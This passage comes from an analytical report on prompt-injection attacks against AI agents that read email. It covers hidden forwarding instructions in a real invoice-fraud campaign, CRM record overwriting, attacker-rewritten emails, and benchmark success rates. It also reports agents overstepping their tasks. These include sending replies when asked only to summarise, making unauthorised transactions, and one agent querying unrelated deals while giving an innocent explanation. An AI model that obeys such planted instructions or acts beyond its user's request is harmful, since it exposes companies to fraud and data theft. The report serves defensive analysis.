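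Attackers can also still get in through email. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on December 3, 2026, describes three ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, by sending an email that the victim doesn't have to click on. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a different product from Copilot Studio, but Microsoft was still finding and closing such gaps 19 months after it blocked Zenity's emails.

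### Checking a tool call before it runs

Besides filtering what the agent reads, Microsoft lets a company check what the agent does by connecting Copilot Studio to a monitoring system, such as Microsoft Defender, another vendor's product or the company's own. Before the agent uses a tool, Copilot Studio sends the monitor the planned action with its arguments, the conversation so far, and the identity of the agent and user. The monitor can then approve or block the action.

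The monitor is better placed to catch Zenity's fourth email than a filter on incoming mail. The filter can only check the email's wording, but the monitor can detect that the agent is about to send several dozen customer records to an address outside the company. Microsoft also describes the monitor detecting attempts to find out what an agent can do and blocking the resulting tool calls, which would apply to Zenity's first two emails. The price change in Tenable's test looks harder to catch, since the agent used the right tool on the right customer's reservation and only the new value was wrong. To catch that, a monitor would need a rule that customers don't set prices.

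The monitor blocks the attack in every example Microsoft gives, but these examples are only illustrations. Microsoft doesn't report how often the monitor misses attacks or blocks legitimate work.

A time limit weakens the check. If the monitor doesn't reply within one second, the agent treats the action as approved and continues, according to Microsoft's announcement of the feature. The limit avoids delays for customers waiting in a chat, but a longer pause would have almost no downside for an agent that processes a mailbox with nobody waiting. The feature is also optional, and administrators have to set it up.

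### A product that is meant to change records when an email arrives

Some companies want emails from outsiders to change their records, because that is how they take orders. Business Central, Microsoft's accounting and business software for smaller companies, includes a Sales Order Agent for this purpose. Microsoft's own example fits the furniture maker from earlier: a lodge emails to ask for a quote for two tables and eight chairs, with a delivery date. The process then alternates between the agent and an employee:

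1. The agent picks up the email, and an employee confirms that it is a genuine request.
2. The agent matches the sender's address to a customer, checks that the furniture is available and creates a quote.
3. An employee reviews the reply with the quote attached, and the agent sends it.
4. The lodge accepts by email, and an employee confirms that message too.
5. The agent converts the quote into an order. An employee approves the email confirming it before the agent sends it.

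The employee mostly approves messages, not edits. A company can add a separate review of each quote the agent creates or changes, but that setting appears to be off by default, judging by Sparkrock's *Set up Sales Order Agent (preview)*, a Microsoft partner's copy of the instructions. The agent can then write a quote into the system before anyone has looked at it. Skipping this review seems a reasonable way to save effort, because a quote is only an offer until somebody sends it, and an employee can still correct or delete it.

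The agent also has much less access than Zenity's copy had. It runs under its own user account, with permissions for handling quotes and orders rather than all the permissions of the employee who set it up. Microsoft's *FAQ for Sales Order Agent* states that the agent can't create customers or invoices, and that it can change quotes at a customer's request but not orders. It also uses only documents that belong to the customer whose address the email came from, so an email from the lodge asking for every other customer's quotes should get none of them.

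The Sales Order Agent is also designed not to change prices or discounts by email, a restriction that an attack like Tenable's free holiday would run into. Business Central calculates the prices, and the agent passes any discount request to an employee. Microsoft doesn't explain whether the agent's permissions enforce this or only its instructions do. This matters because instructions alone didn't protect Tenable's price field. Microsoft tests the agent on more than 70 cases, including some in which it must not promise unauthorised discounts, but the FAQ gives no pass rates.

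The design depends heavily on the sender's address. A thief who has taken over the lodge's mailbox would look like the lodge to the agent, and could order tables for delivery somewhere else. Microsoft's test cases include custom delivery addresses, so the request wouldn't look unusual. To catch the fraud, the employee who confirms the email would have to notice that the delivery address had changed. This old kind of fraud also works on human sales clerks, and the review step leaves the company about as exposed to it as before.

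### Getting records back

Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* describes an attack that damaged CRM records, which neither Zenity's copy nor the two Capsule attacks did. The researchers planted support cases in Salesforce through a public web form, and Salesforce's assistant, Einstein, then overwrote customers' contact details. The attack worked only if the company had added an action for updating contacts, which Einstein doesn't have by default, and an employee asked Einstein an ordinary question about open cases. Zenity pointed out that many companies also have Salesforce turn customer emails into cases, which would give an attacker another way in. Salesforce replied that its engineers already knew of the problem but gave no date for a fix, and the attack still worked when Zenity published.

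Overwriting a field can be harder to undo than deleting the whole record. Salesforce normally keeps deleted records for 15 days in a recycle bin, where a user can restore them. After that, or if someone empties the bin, the company needs a backup. An overwritten email address never goes into the bin, because the record still exists. Salesforce can log old values, but only for fields an administrator selected beforehand, and someone still has to write the old values back. An employee can do this by hand for a few contacts, but for thousands the company would need a backup or a script, and would have to avoid overwriting genuine changes customers had made since the attack.

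The two versions of the Einstein attack differ in whether the original data can be recovered. In Zenity's article, the assistant replaced the contact details with a single address, which destroys the originals unless the company has a log or a backup. In a live demonstration, reported in The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, each new address was at the attacker's domain and contained the customer's original address in encoded form. The company could have decoded these and restored every record. Keeping the originals also helped the attacker, who would receive each customer's mail and could read it and pass it on. Restoring the records would not undo the exposure of messages already intercepted.

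Accounting systems, by contrast, are designed to prevent people from removing mistakes. Once someone posts an invoice in Business Central, its amounts become ledger entries that users can't simply edit or delete. They cancel the invoice with a credit memo, which offsets the amount, or reverse a wrong journal entry with a second entry for the opposite amount. Even a successful correction only offsets the mistake, and both stay in the books so that an auditor can follow what happened.

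The Sales Order Agent can't post documents or create credit memos, so an emailed order can't reach the ledger unless an employee posts it. If an employee posts the thief's order and ships the tables, a credit memo will remove the lodge's debt from the books, but the furniture maker still has to get its tables back. Recovering money that has left the bank is even harder.

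## An invoice fraud email written for AI agents

Researchers staged all the attacks on agents described so far, but on October 22, 2026, the email security vendor Sublime Security saw criminals attempt one. The criminals sent fake invoices to financial controllers, the managers who oversee a company's accounts, and hid an instruction in the emails for any AI agent that might read them. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes Sublime's findings in detail.

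### What the controller saw and what the agent could read

The controller saw an invoice for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. The display name and text made the email look like it was from a co-founder or chief executive of the controller's own company. A made-up chain of replies appeared below, and a 10% discount that was about to expire gave the controller a reason to hurry.

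This part of the email is ordinary fraud. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails that posed as companies' chief executives and asked accounts payable to pay nearly $50,000. The emails included a fake invoice and conversation with the software company ServiceNow. Smalley (2026) reports in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* that the campaign took place in early August and that about 88% of the targets were American. IRONSCALES, another email security company, describes an email even more like the October one. A controller received an invoice for nearly $90,000 in the name of the security company Proofpoint, with a 10% discount for paying the same day.

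The invented conversations matter because they make it look as if someone has already made the decision. In another case from IRONSCALES, the thread included a reply under a real employee's name confirming that the company would pay within a day, so the recipient only had to make a payment that a colleague had apparently approved.

The October email added a hidden instruction for the agent to forward the email, with its PDF invoice unchanged, to an accounts-payable address. The criminals made the passage too small and pale to see, and wrote the instruction in special characters that mail programs don't display. Software can convert these characters back into ordinary letters, and some language models can read them directly.

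Sublime blacked out parts of the forwarding address, so it isn't clear who would have received the email. Trent takes the recipient to be the target company's own accounts-payable process. The address included a plus sign followed by a tag based on the controller's username. Many mail systems ignore such tags when deciding where to deliver a message. If the criminals controlled the mailbox, perhaps through a lookalike domain, they could have used the tag to see whose agent had obeyed, which would be useful to know before sending a more ambitious email.

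### Why forwarding is enough

The criminals asked the agent to forward an invoice to accounts payable, not to pay anything, change a bank account or search for secrets. A controller might forward invoices several times a day, and an agent needs only permission to send mail to do the same. A company could keep its agent out of the accounting system and the bank, consider it safe, and still be exposed to this attack.

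Forwarding changes who appears to have sent the invoice. Sublime detected the campaign partly because the email made a financial request from an untrusted sender and the sender had never written to the company before. If the agent forwards the email within the company, the new copy comes from the controller's real account, which shows neither sign. A clerk who would hesitate over a stranger's invoice then receives it from the manager in charge of the accounts, with what looks like the chief executive's approval underneath.

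Forwarding also weakens the separation of duties. The clerk may assume that the controller checked the invoice before forwarding it, when the controller might not have opened the email. If so, one of the two checks is lost without anyone deciding to skip it. This is another confused deputy problem, but here the agent lets the attacker exploit the controller's credibility with a colleague, which database permissions don't control.

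The trick works only if a company treats a forwarded email as evidence that an invoice is legitimate. A company that pays only invoices matching a purchase order would find no order for this one, and calling the supposed supplier on a number already on file would also expose the fraud. But Australia's cyber security agency notes that payment approvals at small businesses often rely on trust and email rather than independent checks, according to Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*.

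The controller can easily correct the forwarding before the clerk acts on the invoice, either by telling the clerk to ignore the message or by recalling it if both use Exchange. A company that looked only at how reversible the agent's own action was would therefore underestimate the danger, because a person makes the irreversible change later.

### How the models reacted

Sublime tested the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, others included it in their summary of the email, and some identified the attack and recommended reporting the message.

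Trent doesn't mention any model that forwarded the email, but he also doesn't say whether the models had a tool for forwarding. The reactions he describes sound like those of an assistant asked for a summary, so they are weak evidence of what an agent with permission to send mail would have done. Some models may not have mentioned the text because the software around them removed the invisible characters first, or because they read the instruction and ignored it. Removing invisible characters wouldn't protect against an instruction written in ordinary letters.

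There is no documented case of this campaign stealing money through an agent, and no public figure for how many emails the criminals sent or how many recipients had an agent reading their mail. The lack of a known victim is weak evidence that the attack failed everywhere, because an email security company sees the messages that arrive but not the payments that customers or others make afterwards. A company that paid might never learn that an agent had forwarded the invoice, because the record would show a message from the controller.

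### Getting the money back

If the clerk pays the invoice, the company may lose the money for good. GlobeSt (2026) reports a near miss at the property company Savoy Equity, which received a convincing request for $50,000 after someone hacked a vendor's email system. Linburg, who described the incident on X, summed up what would have happened if the company had paid: "No recovery. No insurance. Just gone." Travis Simcox, who investigates cyber threats at The Baldwin Group, told GlobeSt that wire transfers are "hard or impossible to reverse in the case of fraud".

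The company's chances of recovering the money depend on how it paid. A wire transfer is normally final once the recipient's bank has accepted it. ACH, the network that American companies use for payroll and many supplier payments, allows certain errors to be reversed, such as a duplicate payment or a wrong amount. Paying a fake invoice doesn't fit that category well, because the company sent the amount it intended to the account it intended and was wrong only about who owned the account. Instant payments arrive within seconds and are generally final too, so the thief can move the money before anyone reviews the payment.

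With any of these methods, the victim's bank can ask the recipient's bank to freeze the money and send it back. The victim's bank usually can't take the money back itself, and the request achieves little if the account is already empty. The most important time limit is therefore how long the thief leaves the money in the account, which might be minutes. Formal rights to a refund depend on the country and the payment system, and are often weaker for businesses than for consumers.

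The payment is easiest to stop before it reaches the bank. If the furniture maker adds the fake invoice to Friday's payment run on a Tuesday, anyone who becomes suspicious by Thursday can remove it. If the company pays at once to get the discount, it loses that time to catch the fraud, which is presumably why the criminals offered the discount.

### What hidden text in real mail was for

The October campaign was unusual. A few months earlier, in about May 2026, Sublime researchers Bertiger and Wescott wrote that attacks on agents that manage mailboxes were mostly proofs of concept and would remain uncommon until many people used such agents. Less than 1% of what they saw resembled the attacks in the headlines, in which an attacker uses a command to try to make a model break its rules.

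Most of the hidden text they found was meant to get past security filters. One email, a fake warning about cloud storage, contained the text of a genuine Adidas newsletter in zero-size type. Another, about health insurance, contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. Neither passage gave a model any instructions. The senders hoped that a filter using AI would weigh the harmless text against the suspicious parts and let the email through. Sublime's software caught both emails. "We did not see it work," Wescott told IT Brew, although he could imagine it working. He had seen a few dozen different examples that week.

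Sublime calls this indirect prompt injection, using the term more loosely than Greshake and colleagues do. Barracuda, another email security company, calls what seems to be the same trick "text salting" and found more than a million phishing emails that used it, according to the OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026). The choice of name greatly affects the statistics, because a company that counts every hidden newsletter as a prompt injection can report an enormous number of attacks even if none was aimed at an agent.

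In June, Sublime reported a phishing campaign that came closer to a real injection. The emails contained a link to a fake login page, then a large blank space, then text written as if an AI system were describing its own work. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, explain that the text was disguised as technical data from a web browser. They think the criminals wanted an AI scanner to mistake it for its own reasoning and overlook the link. This attack, too, targeted the filter. If it had worked, the scanner would have delivered an email it should have blocked, but a person would still have had to click the link and type in a password.

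In September, Microsoft (2026) described a search for hidden instructions in email, which looked for the kind of invisible characters used in the October campaign. The first version kept flagging the emojis for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which legitimately contain these characters. After Microsoft excluded those emojis, most of the remaining hits came from other security products and from researchers testing or forwarding examples.

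On February 9, 2026, the number of emails flagged in a day jumped from about 21,000 to more than 1.3 million. The daily count later reached 2.37 million, and the campaign stayed large until mid-May, with pauses at weekends. About 96% of the flagged emails came from senders whose names suggested business loans. Microsoft's researchers examined a sample and found no instructions for AI. The senders had put an invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding" so that a filter searching for the word wouldn't find it. The trick achieved little against Microsoft's own filters, which flagged over 99% of the messages through checks that didn't rely on the characters.

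Invisible characters are therefore a good sign that an email is suspicious, but they don't reliably show that someone is attacking an agent. Microsoft's finding also suggests that few criminals were using these characters to give agents instructions before the summer of 2026, at least in the mail that Microsoft could see. The finding doesn't cover instructions hidden in other ways, and the researchers looked at only a sample of the flagged messages.

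By autumn, more of the reported examples targeted assistants that work for the recipient. On October 7, two weeks before the invoice campaign, Barracuda described emails that combined a password-protected attachment for the human reader with a hidden instruction for the reader's AI assistant. Even if the person ignored the email, the assistant might present it as urgent in an inbox summary. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda didn't say how widespread these emails were.

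Barracuda's real-life examples also include an invoice email with a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a fake "priority action" to its summary, telling the employee to change a supplier's payment details. The assistant needs no write permission, because the employee who reads the misleading summary edits the record and sends the money. Barracuda recommends that a person approve all payments and changes to suppliers' details, which is sensible, but in this attack a person is already making the change. Approval helps only if the approver checks the request against something other than the assistant's summary, for example by calling the supplier.

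Criminals have also used websites to try to get money from agents. In July, the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. A machine-written summary of the same research, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), mentions financial losses, so attacks on agents may have led to theft even though there is no known theft from the invoice campaign. Also in July, Proofpoint reported that criminals were selling prompt injection tools on underground forums, according to Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*. If the tools work, people who send fake invoices won't need to know how to hide text in them.

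Nearly all this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Sublime Security's product page, *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, lists its report on the invoice campaign under October 26. The company observed the campaign on October 22, one day after publishing a post called "Stop email prompt injection to safely enable AI agents in the inbox". The timing was convenient for Sublime, but it could be innocent, since a company that has just built a detector for an attack is likely to start finding that attack. Sublime had also told readers throughout the spring that such attacks were rare, which makes its report of one more credible.

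A bigger problem is that these companies can count only the attacks their software detects. Hidden instructions are easier to catch than open requests, as Anthropic's browser tests suggested. An email worded like a real supplier's that openly asks for an invoice to be forwarded to accounts payable may not be counted in any of these figures.

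## How often attacks succeed against the models of 2026

Email security companies can count the malicious emails that arrive, but they can't tell how many would make an agent act. Measuring that requires attacking the models and counting the successes. AI companies publish the success rates in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, and the rates have fallen quickly. In one demanding test, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 5.5% chance of success against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and a 2.0% chance against its successor, Opus 5, released in July 2026.

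### The Gray Swan benchmark

Both figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. The test is Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, built it with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several model developers. Participants in a competition looked for attacks that worked on leading models in 28 scenarios, in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. After removing duplicates, Anthropic selected 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models.

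The attacks are therefore stronger than a random sample of what people tried. But nobody rewrote them after seeing how Opus 5 reacted, which a determined criminal might do.

Anthropic describes the attacks as attempts to cause "irreversible harmful actions" and lists four kinds: stealing private data, destroying data, compromising a system and causing unintended financial transactions. These aren't always irreversible in the sense used so far, since a company can sometimes restore deleted files or stop a payment in time. The benchmark doesn't measure whether anyone could repair what the agent did. The published rates also combine the four kinds of harm, so the furniture maker can't use them to judge whether its agent is more likely to leak a price list or to pay a thief.

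Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5, Anthropic's other recent models. Among other companies' models, Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%. The three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had rates of 20.0% (Sol), 30.4% (Terra) and 43.9% (Luna). A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher rate than for 15 attempts against Opus 5.

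Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some, so any resulting bias would be against Claude. Anthropic does not consider the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro directly comparable, because the people who wrote the attacks had been able to practise on that model. Opus 5 might likewise have scored somewhat worse if they had been able to practise on it.

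### No successes in 129 browser scenarios

In the browser tests described in the Opus 5 card, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with "auto mode" switched on. Anthropic planted instructions in 129 browser environments that it had kept out of training, and made ten attempts in each. A program in each environment checked whether the attack had worked. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its headline from this result but also explains that the result depends on auto mode.

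Auto mode adds two checks to the model. One inspects the results of tool calls for planted instructions before the model acts on them, and the other is a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Without either check, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.7% of attempts when the model used extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before acting, and in 4.3% when it didn't. For a company that uses Opus 5 in its own software without comparable checks, these rates are more relevant than the 0% rate with auto mode.

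For some models, most of the protection comes from the checks. Against Mythos 5, 29.7% of attempts succeeded when the model ran on its own, and none succeeded in auto mode.

Even though no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, one could still succeed in the next. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent handles, this result would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to about 2.3% of situations being vulnerable. They aren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

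According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 showed no successful attacks across 129 environments with safeguards on and extended thinking off. In July's results for the same model, also without extended thinking, an attack succeeded in one environment, which must have been a single attempt out of 1,290. That is still a very good result, but a company that took May's zero to mean attacks could not succeed would have been wrong by July. The safeguards or the attacks may have changed in between.

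### Why the rates can't be ranked

OpenAI also used Gray Swan's benchmark, but its results do not appear to be directly comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) puts the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts at 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's figure for Sol was 20.0%, seven percentage points lower than OpenAI's, although the benchmark name and the number of attempts were the same.

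The most likely reason is that OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 attacks, including some from a later round of the competition in April. OpenAI also tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic tested Opus 5 without safeguards. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant. Each company's own before-and-after comparison is more reliable, and both show a large improvement.

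OpenAI's internal tests give much lower rates. They use GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models. The model's failure rate on attacks arriving through outside content, the main concern for an agent that reads a mailbox, fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. On direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, Astra failed 0.01% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported the same pattern for GPT-5.6, which resisted attacks typed into the chat better than those that came through tools and outside content.

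A model trained against GPT-Red may have learned the patterns typical of GPT-Red's attacks. That would help explain why Astra does so well in the internal test and less well against attacks that people wrote for a competition, though the two tests also count results differently.

How much the counting matters is easiest to see within one model. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking in Anthropic's three tests against adaptive or professional attackers:

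| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Attacks succeeded in the highest share of attempts in the browser and in very few attempts in coding. However, at least one attack worked in a third of the coding scenarios, the highest share of any setting. Part of the difference arises because the attacker had 200 tries at each coding task and only ten in each browser environment. The attackers were also different. In the coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker had practised on the same 40 tasks with earlier models, and in the computer test it practised on the test cases directly.

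Even the ranking of Anthropic's own models depends on the test. Sonnet 5 resisted attacks less well than Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark and when operating a computer, but better when coding and much better in the browser, where only 0.93% of attempts succeeded without safeguards. Someone choosing a model for an email agent can't simply pick the one with the best score, because none of the three settings in the table involves an agent reading a mailbox through an API.

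Newer results change this only slightly. On September 1, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the Gray Swan benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the document. It also said that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances, and that it refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models tested. Evidently, a model can become more resistant to prompt injection even as it

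becomes less likely to refuse malicious requests from its own user. The latest Claude models date from November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and July's rates may not apply to them.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker can usually send more than one email. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When kp is small, this is roughly kp. For example, an attack that works once in 500 tries on average has about a 3% chance of working at least once in 15 tries.

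Opus 5's rate for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark was 0.2%, or one in 500, and its rate for 15 attempts was 2.0%, not 3%. The reported rate is lower than the formula predicts in other published results too, and the gap becomes enormous for large numbers of attempts:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan indirect injection | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
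| Opus 4.8, same test | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 results come from VentureBeat. Neither set of tests used the indirect-injection benchmark's 28 scenarios, so the rows show how each rate grows with repeated attempts but can't be used to compare the models' safety.

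Opus 4.6 shows most clearly how the formula overestimates the success of repeated attacks. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula, which treats attempts as independent, predicts a success rate above 78.6% after eight attempts and near certainty after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

These percentages happen to match 11 of 14 and 8 of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic used 14 scenarios in its July computer tests. If the percentages are those fractions, the attacker succeeded in 11 scenarios and failed in the other three, however often it tried. The 17.8% would then be an average over scenarios that ranged from easy to impossible. Trying again helps an attacker a great deal, but only where the agent is somewhat vulnerable.

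Successful attacks were even more concentrated in Opus 5's test at operating a computer. The attacker made 2,800 attempts, 200 in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of them succeeded, which is about 15. All of these were in the same scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%. If successes had been independent and equally likely in every scenario, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about nine of them.

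Whether this is good news for a company depends on which scenario its set-up resembles. A company whose set-up resembles one of the 13 can withstand 200 malicious emails, but one whose set-up resembles the fourteenth has about a 69% chance of being breached within 15 attempts, assuming that attempts within that scenario are independent. The published average of 0.54% doesn't show this difference. The 2.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark is also an average, over 28 scenarios, so it could mean a 2% risk in each of them, or a 56% risk in one and none in the others.

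A company can't work out its own risk by putting a published rate into the formula, because the result overstates the risk for most companies and greatly understates it for a few. To find out which group it is in, a company would have to attack its own agent many times, with the agent's usual tools and instructions in place.

### Is the problem nearly solved?

In a comment quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that combining a well-aligned model with the check on incoming text and auto mode brings the attack success rate down to "~0". Within their limited scope, the browser results support him. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts in the same test succeeded against Opus 4.8, and the rate against Opus 5 was almost 90% lower.

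Anthropic also points out that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenario and retry hundreds of times. A real attacker doesn't usually know how the target's agent is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

Both points matter less for email than for most kinds of attack. Zenity's researchers learned what their agent could do by asking it in two emails. A criminal can also send one email to each of 200 companies, rather than 200 emails to one company, so that none of them notices a pattern.

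Even a small success rate can become a practical problem if enough malicious emails reach the agent. The furniture maker's agent might read hundreds of messages a day, but only the malicious ones that get past the mail filter count here. Suppose one gets through every week, each with the 0.2% chance of success that Opus 5 showed for a single attempt. By the formula, the company then has a 10% chance of at least one harmful action over a year. That isn't negligible for an agent that can change bank details, though many companies would accept a similar risk from a human clerk.

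If 1,000 companies run agents like this one, together they receive 52,000 malicious emails in a year, and about 104 of them succeed. Unlike the risk to a single company, this total doesn't depend on whether the attacks succeed independently of one another. If the successes cluster, fewer companies are harmed, but some are harmed repeatedly. A success rate that looks excellent to a company choosing a model can still look profitable to attackers.

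The 0.2% is only a placeholder for the unknown success rate in real mailboxes. It may be too high, because most criminals won't write attacks as good as the ones Gray Swan selected, and because a company can add safeguards. It may also be too low, because many agents run on less resistant models than Opus 5, and an attacker who adapts to a particular agent can succeed more often than a fixed list of attacks. The rates also don't measure how much damage a successful attack does, which depends on what data the agent is allowed to change and how long anyone has to reverse the change.

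A test by the security vendor Reco shows that a model with good benchmark scores can still fail in an ordinary business system. Fable 5 had an attack success rate of 2.8% over 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder. Reco ran it as a customer-records agent in Salesforce's Agentforce, with instructions to treat the contents of records as data and never follow commands in them. Reco then planted an "internal CRM routing note" in a sales lead, telling the agent to look up an unrelated company's deals. The agent did so while drafting a follow-up message, and explained the search as a quick check to avoid interfering with an existing deal. That innocent explanation would make the mistake hard for the user to spot. The planted note made the agent read data, not change it, and one success doesn't establish a rate.

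Even a model that attackers could not redirect would sometimes make harmful changes to data. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking records and complicated permissions, where every task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and GPT-6 Astra in 6.8%. With a policy on when to stop and ask the user, which customers get by default, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. The policy helped the weaker model far more than the stronger one, and Astra's rate of leaking data hardly changed (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday work. But they suggest that, for the best models, confusion may cause bad payments at least as often as attacks do.

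The case for "nearly solved" depends on the two layers of auto mode failing independently, as Anthropic intends, but they may not. If the check on incoming text and the check on outgoing actions each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are independent, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. The formula for repeated attempts also assumes independence, and the assumption can fail here for the same reason. A malicious email that is worded like a routine request and asks for something the agent does every day gives both checks little to detect, so the attacks that get past one layer are the most likely to get past the other.

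## Emails that sound like ordinary business requests

An email can mislead an agent without looking like an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the social engineering used on people. Its example, which outside researchers reported in 2025, reads like a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring. Below a list of tasks, the email says the reader's assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles and asks it to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. The email worked half the time in tests where the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about new employees. OpenAI argues that a filter reading such an email has to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

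### One clause in 4,200 pairs of emails

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested how detectors and models handle emails like this. Abdelnabi also co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced indirect prompt injection. The new paper appeared in May 2026 and was revised in November.

The researchers had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed mainly in one clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends the latest draft of a supplier agreement. One version cites a company framework under which "your email assistant has been pre-authorized to send acknowledgment emails". The other says only that an automated reply confirming receipt is fine. Neither contains invisible text or a phrase such as "ignore all instructions", and both mention the assistant, so a filter can't separate them by looking for a telltale word.

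Each email went to an assistant that could send replies and had been given one of two user requests. In the restrictive request, the user asked only for a summary of the inbox, so the assistant should have sent nothing, regardless of the email's content. In the permissive request, the user asked it to reply and confirm receipt.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian first tested the emails on two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, and measured the results as AUROC. This is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen email with the false approval as more suspicious than a randomly chosen email without it. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

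Both detectors received only the email. From that alone, even an excellent detector would have had little way to tell whether the user had really approved automatic replies. The scores are therefore better evidence of the limits of filtering incoming mail than of the quality of these two products.

The researchers then tested two models with both the email and the user's request. One was Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter open model from Meta. The other was SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection. The table shows how often each model sent a reply.

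| Model | Summary only, no claim of approval | Summary only, false approval | Replies allowed, no claim of approval | Replies allowed, false approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign sent far more unauthorised replies than Llama, the model it came from. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training taught it to ignore the typical wording of attacks, or assumed that an agent should never act on outside text, which conflicted with this test's instructions to send mail whenever appropriate. Neither model sent any mail in response to 4,300 cruder attacks that people had written for a public contest, but when the user asked for a warning about suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of these attacks and SecAlign only 54.6%.

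The false approval made little difference, adding about four percentage points for Llama and three for SecAlign. Both models mostly replied because an email invited a reply, even though the user had asked only for a summary. This part of the experiment is stronger evidence that the models went beyond their task than that the lie deceived them.

### Forging the user's own words

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer and more careful model, replied to the original emails in only one of the 150 scenarios the researchers sampled (0.67%). They then had a second copy of Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the emails. This attacker had access to the assistant's instructions and received feedback from a judge on what to improve after each failure. It had three separate runs of up to 15 attempts in each scenario, and the attack counted as successful if the assistant sent any email at all. With the rewritten emails, the attack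 succeeded in 145 of the 150 scenarios (96.7%).

One of the published examples concerns a manager called Michelle, who has asked for a summary of messages about training. In the original email, someone from human resources says that a colleague in compliance has cleared Michelle's assistant to confirm her team's attendance. Claude reports the claim to Michelle and doesn't act on it. The attacker then tries three new versions:

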